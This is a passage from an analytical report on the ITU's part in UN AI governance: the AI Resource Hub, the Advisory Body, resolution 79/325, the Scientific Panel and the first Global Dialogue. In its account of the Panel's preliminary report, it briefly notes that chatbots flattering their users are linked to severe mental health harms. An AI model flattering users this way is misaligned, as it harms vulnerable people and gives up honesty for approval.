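The UN AI Resource Hub puts the same kind of information into a public database. UNDP, the ITU and UNESCO built it from the Activities Report and launched it on 15 December 2025. According to the ITU's *UN working group launches new AI resource hub*, users can search by sector, region or theme. The search relies on a standard set of labels for all agencies, which also covers the type of activity, such as a workshop or a fellowship.

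This is an improvement on a 500-page document arranged by agency. One project on the Hub uses satellite images and machine learning to monitor mining sites in South Africa and Lesotho. An official in Lesotho can find it by region, without having to know that it belongs to the secretariat of the UN convention on desertification. The Hub also links to more specialised collections, such as UNESCO's observatory on AI ethics and the International Labour Organization's on AI and work. The ITU has announced that the next step is an interface based on generative AI.

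UN staff can also submit and update entries in the Hub themselves, without waiting for a yearly edition, and each entity has a contact person for this. The ITU counted over 700 projects shortly before the launch, over 750 at the launch and over 800 by the end of March 2026.

That is growth of roughly 10% since the 2024 edition came out in July 2025, far slower than the 80% between the last two editions. Agencies may have already caught up on projects they had previously failed to report, leaving fewer to add, or staff may submit less when no deadline is approaching. Such comparisons are also harder to make with a constantly changing database, unless someone saves a copy each year. If the Hub is replacing the yearly report, the UN may lose its only time series of AI activities, though it will gain a better directory.

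The quality of the entries still depends on the people who submit them. One entry on the Hub's home page is listed under the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), but it describes an ITU training project and does not mention the FAO. Country totals also vary, from "165+" on the home page to 193 in a 2026 ITU briefing. The higher figure is the number of UN member states, so it probably includes projects labelled as global.

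### Does anyone use it?

The ITU and its partners mainly want the report and the Hub to help people find the right contact in the UN and to reduce duplication. The first aim is modest, and the entries plausibly achieve it. UNESCO's entries give names and email addresses, so a government that wants help with AI supervision could write directly to the official in charge.

There is much less evidence on the second aim. The ITU, which compiles the Activities Report, has used it in an analysis of gaps in the UN's AI work. In its March 2026 report to the Council, the ITU gave the Hub's size but not the number of visitors, searches or enquiries. There seems to be no public evaluation of the Hub or of the reports that preceded it.

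A search on the Hub can reveal that two agencies are building similar tools. To end the duplication, one of them would have to give up its project or agree to share, and neither the ITU nor the AI Working Group can make it do so. The most convincing evidence that the Hub reduces duplication would be a case of an agency finding another's tool there and adopting it instead of building its own. The Hub was less than four months old when the ITU reported to the Council, which is early to expect such a case, but seven years of reports had preceded it.

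## What part did the ITU play in the Advisory Body, the Global Digital Compact and the bodies that followed?

When the UN began to design new bodies for AI in 2023, the ITU contributed analysis and later staff, but others made the decisions. The Advisory Body proposed the Panel and the Dialogue, member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create them, and the General Assembly set their terms in 2025.

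### The Advisory Body

Guterres proposed an advisory group on AI in 2020 and formed it in October 2023, with members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN AI Advisory Body's final report of September 2024, states that members took part in a personal capacity, not as representatives of organisations. The ITU therefore had no vote. The report is a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse all of it.

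UN agencies could still give their views to the Advisory Body, which received over 250 written submissions and held more than 40 meetings with governments, UN entities and others. The ITU's main documented input was the White Paper, which the HLCP offered as a joint contribution from the whole UN system.

It is hard to tell how much the Advisory Body took from the White Paper. According to the CEB, UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos told the HLCP that the Advisory Body's final report had "rich references" to UN agencies' instruments, drawn from the White Paper's analysis. Ramos co-chaired the group that wrote the White Paper, so she was judging her own work. Her claim is plausible for the list of instruments, because the agencies knew their own instruments best and the Advisory Body had less than a year to do its work.

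It is less convincing for the main ideas. Both documents support a scientific panel and prefer a network of institutions to a new agency, but the Advisory Body had already adopted "networked" governance as a principle in its interim report of December 2023, four months before the HLCP approved the White Paper.

The final report makes seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network of training centres, a global fund, a framework for data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. The Advisory Body considered recommending a full international agency for AI but decided against it for the time being. It added that more acute risks could justify stronger powers, including monitoring and enforcement.

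The AI office would have affected the ITU most. The office would have reported to the UN Secretary-General, supported the other new bodies and helped the UN "speak with one voice" on AI. Some of its staff would have come on loan from the ITU, UNESCO and other agencies. The Advisory Body wanted the office in the Secretariat because AI affects every field, while each agency's mandate covers only part of the subject.

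The agencies would have kept their mandates and budgets, but UN headquarters in New York would probably have taken over from the ITU and UNESCO in leading the coordination of the UN's AI work.

### What governments took up in the Compact

Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement rather than a treaty, in the same month. They accepted the scientific panel and the dialogue, replaced the proposed global fund with a request for voluntary financing options, and did not create a dedicated AI office.

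Instead, in paragraph 72, they proposed an office to coordinate digital cooperation across the UN, "working closely with existing mechanisms". This became ODET, which grew out of the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy. The wording allowed the AI Working Group to continue but did not settle whether the group or ODET would lead on AI. The HLCP could not settle this either because, as its chair reminded members in Madrid, Guterres was leading the Compact's implementation and it was outside the committee's remit.

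The ITU's own part in the Compact is hard to isolate. The ITU's Lamanauskas and a UNESCO representative told the HLCP that the AI Working Group had contributed to the agreement. The CEB's record of the meeting does not link the group's work to any particular provision or mention a separate submission from the ITU.

Since then, the formal division of labour between ODET and the ITU has been less clear in practice. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, a 2026 ITU press release, describes ODET as the UN's "system-wide focal point" for digital cooperation, advising senior leaders and supporting the Compact. The ITU's role is mainly technical, but it also co-leads the AI Working Group and worked with UNESCO to coordinate preparations for the first Dialogue, a task that was as much diplomatic as technical.

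The ITU has also taken up part of the Advisory Body's proposal on standards. It told its Council that it had worked with the standards organisations ISO and IEC to create a database of over 800 AI standards and publications. The Advisory Body wanted an exchange that would keep a register of standards, debate their quality and identify gaps. A database can serve as the register, but debating quality and identifying gaps require experts who are willing to criticise each other's standards.

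### Resolution 79/325 and its drafts

The Compact left the details of the Panel and the Dialogue to the General Assembly. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which produced a first draft in March 2025 and four revisions by July. On 26 August, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote.

In the second revision of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, from 4 June, the Assembly would have asked Guterres to provide secretariat support by drawing on "UN system-wide capacities". Negotiators added "including those from the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI" in the third revision, from 24 June, and the final version keeps the reference to the group. It is not clear from the drafts who asked for the addition.

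The addition gave the ITU and UNESCO, as the group's co-chairs, a strong claim to a place in the secretariat, but it did not put them in charge, because the Assembly addressed its request to Guterres. The resolution mentions the ITU by name only as the organiser of AI for Good, the event alongside which the first Dialogue would take place.

In the third revision, negotiators also tightened the rules for the Panel by requiring candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the second revision had only encouraged. They also excluded UN employees from membership, so ITU staff could support the Panel but not sit on it.

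Governments disagreed most about what should follow the first two Dialogues. The second revision provided for a chapter on AI governance in the Compact's review. The third went further and provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance before the review. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes this as a contentious point. The fourth revision replaced the resolution with a declaration, and the final text provides only for consultations to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". Governments can use these in the review but do not have to act on them.

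The Assembly also excluded military AI from both bodies' work. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) points out that this raises questions about technology with both civilian and military uses.

### Two new bodies and no new budget

Guterres had to provide the secretariat "within existing resources and mandates", which meant the Assembly approved no extra money for it. The UN Secretariat could take staff from other work, agencies could contribute from their own budgets, and donors could help if they made their contributions public.

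In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2025), Mishra and Manger argued that the two bodies needed predictable funding to be credible. The UN was cutting its workforce, and ODET had only a handful of posts and relied heavily on voluntary contributions. They also worried that technology companies could use donations to gain political influence, and asked for clear rules on vetting donors. Manger works on UN AI governance at the German Foreign Office, but wrote in a personal capacity.

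The Advisory Body had made the best case for using existing resources a year earlier, when it argued that the UN's current institutions already have funding and administrative processes, which a new institution would have to negotiate. Both bodies started on time, which gives this argument some support so far.

The UN's *FAQ* also names the donors who helped participants from developing countries attend the first Dialogue. It lists the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry, and no technology companies. This is somewhat reassuring, but the list doesn't cover ODET's other funding.

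The lack of new money probably made the ITU more necessary, because it had staff in Geneva and an annual summit with a venue. However, the ITU was also seeking more money for its AI work.

### Selecting and serving the Panel

The joint secretariat consists of the ITU, UNESCO and ODET, with support from Guterres's executive office. Its first large task was to help set up the Panel. Under resolution 79/325, Guterres issued an open call and recommended 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly then appointed them.

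The ITU told its Council that it had played "an active role in the selection process", but did not explain what it did. Its role could have ranged from clerical work, such as checking that applications were complete, to drawing up a shortlist, which would have given it real influence over the membership. Whatever it did, Guterres and the Assembly were responsible for the formal decisions.

The Panel first met online on 3 March 2026. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The secretariat worked with them on setting up thematic working groups and "other substantive elements", so its role appears to go beyond logistics, though the experts remain responsible for the findings.

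The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise its findings in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The Panel also documents links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe mental health harms, a subject far from the ITU's usual work. The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

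### Preparing the first Dialogue

The President of the General Assembly launched the Dialogue in New York in September 2025 and appointed the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to co-chair its first full session. The co-chairs chose the main topics and wrote the summary. The ITU and UNESCO coordinated the preparations, which included meetings with governments and others, a consultation of UN agencies through the AI Working Group, and an online portal that drew 1,532 written submissions.

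Civil society organisations seem to have understood that the two co-chairs were in charge. When they wanted better access, they addressed their letter, Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), to the co-chairs and only copied in UN agencies.

In the submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The ITU's programme emphasises training and connectivity, which is closer to the governments' priorities.

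The ITU also wanted to contribute to the substance of the UN's meeting. It proposed the "Ten Pillars for AI Governance", which came out of its own AI Governance Dialogue at the 2025 summit. The UN's account of the preparations does not mention the pillars. The co-chairs instead grouped the seven subjects in resolution 79/325 into four themes: opportunities, gaps between countries, safety, and human rights.

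### What the Dialogue produced

According to the UN, more than 3,000 people took part in the Geneva meeting in July 2026, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. Bogdan-Martin was one of five speakers at the opening.

At the meeting, Guterres announced a pledge on child safety and a network for AI capacity building, and again called for a global fund. An online hub listed over 350 commitments and initiatives from governments, companies and others. All were voluntary, and the total includes new promises, announcements and existing projects.

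The main result was the co-chairs' 18-page summary, released on 8 September. The co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" on four points: AI has great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity; large gaps between countries persist; AI must respect human rights and protect children in particular; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

These points are not legally binding. States take on legal duties mainly through treaties that they choose to join. Even a General Assembly resolution is usually only a recommendation to them, although they negotiate its wording and can vote against it. The co-chairs' summary has even less force, because it contains two ambassadors' observations on what others said and no commitments by governments.

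The UN defends this as a deliberate choice that lets all countries take part without the constraints of a negotiation. That is a reasonable way to start when governments disagree, but Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that a text governments have not negotiated has less political weight.

### How governments and civil society judged it

Governments seem to agree less on human rights than the co-chairs' summary suggests. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared several government statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law, whereas the joint statement by the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, and China did not mention human rights. Neither did the statements by Japan and Türkiye. A government that leaves human rights out of a short speech does not necessarily oppose them. *Dialogue as Governance*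 found more common ground on access to AI technology.

The United States took part only at working level. A White House adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth, while the EU called for an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) treat the United States as absent or peripheral and argue that this sent an important political signal.

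Policy experts who met later in July had mixed views of the Dialogue, Tanner and colleagues report. Several saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see where it would lead.

Five civil society coalitions welcomed the Dialogue as "an important start" in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They complained that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little representation and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly to each other. Their requests included help with visas, confirmation for speakers, and two weeks' notice of changes to panels, which are part of the secretariat's work and therefore the ITU's. The ITU and its partners can meet these requests without an agreement between governments.

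Aneja and Gupta's main criticism, which is harder to answer, is that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms, and that the UN lacks the authority to turn another discussion into enforceable commitments. They want the Dialogue to work towards mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits on AI. Only governments could give it that role, and in 2025 they would not even commit to negotiating a declaration.

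### New York and the review of the Compact

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must also hold the consultations on "common understandings". The first co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

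The ITU remains in the joint secretariat, but the meeting will no longer be held alongside its summit. The UN describes the ITU and UNESCO as coordinators of the first Dialogue only, so ODET, which is part of the Secretariat in New York, could well play a larger role in the second.

The results will then go to the review of the Compact during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation expects the review that month, while Oweke (2026), in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, puts it between October 2027 and August 2028. Oweke, who represented developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, writes that governments could renew the Panel and the Dialogue, let the Dialogue negotiate its conclusions, start work on a legal instrument, or close both bodies.
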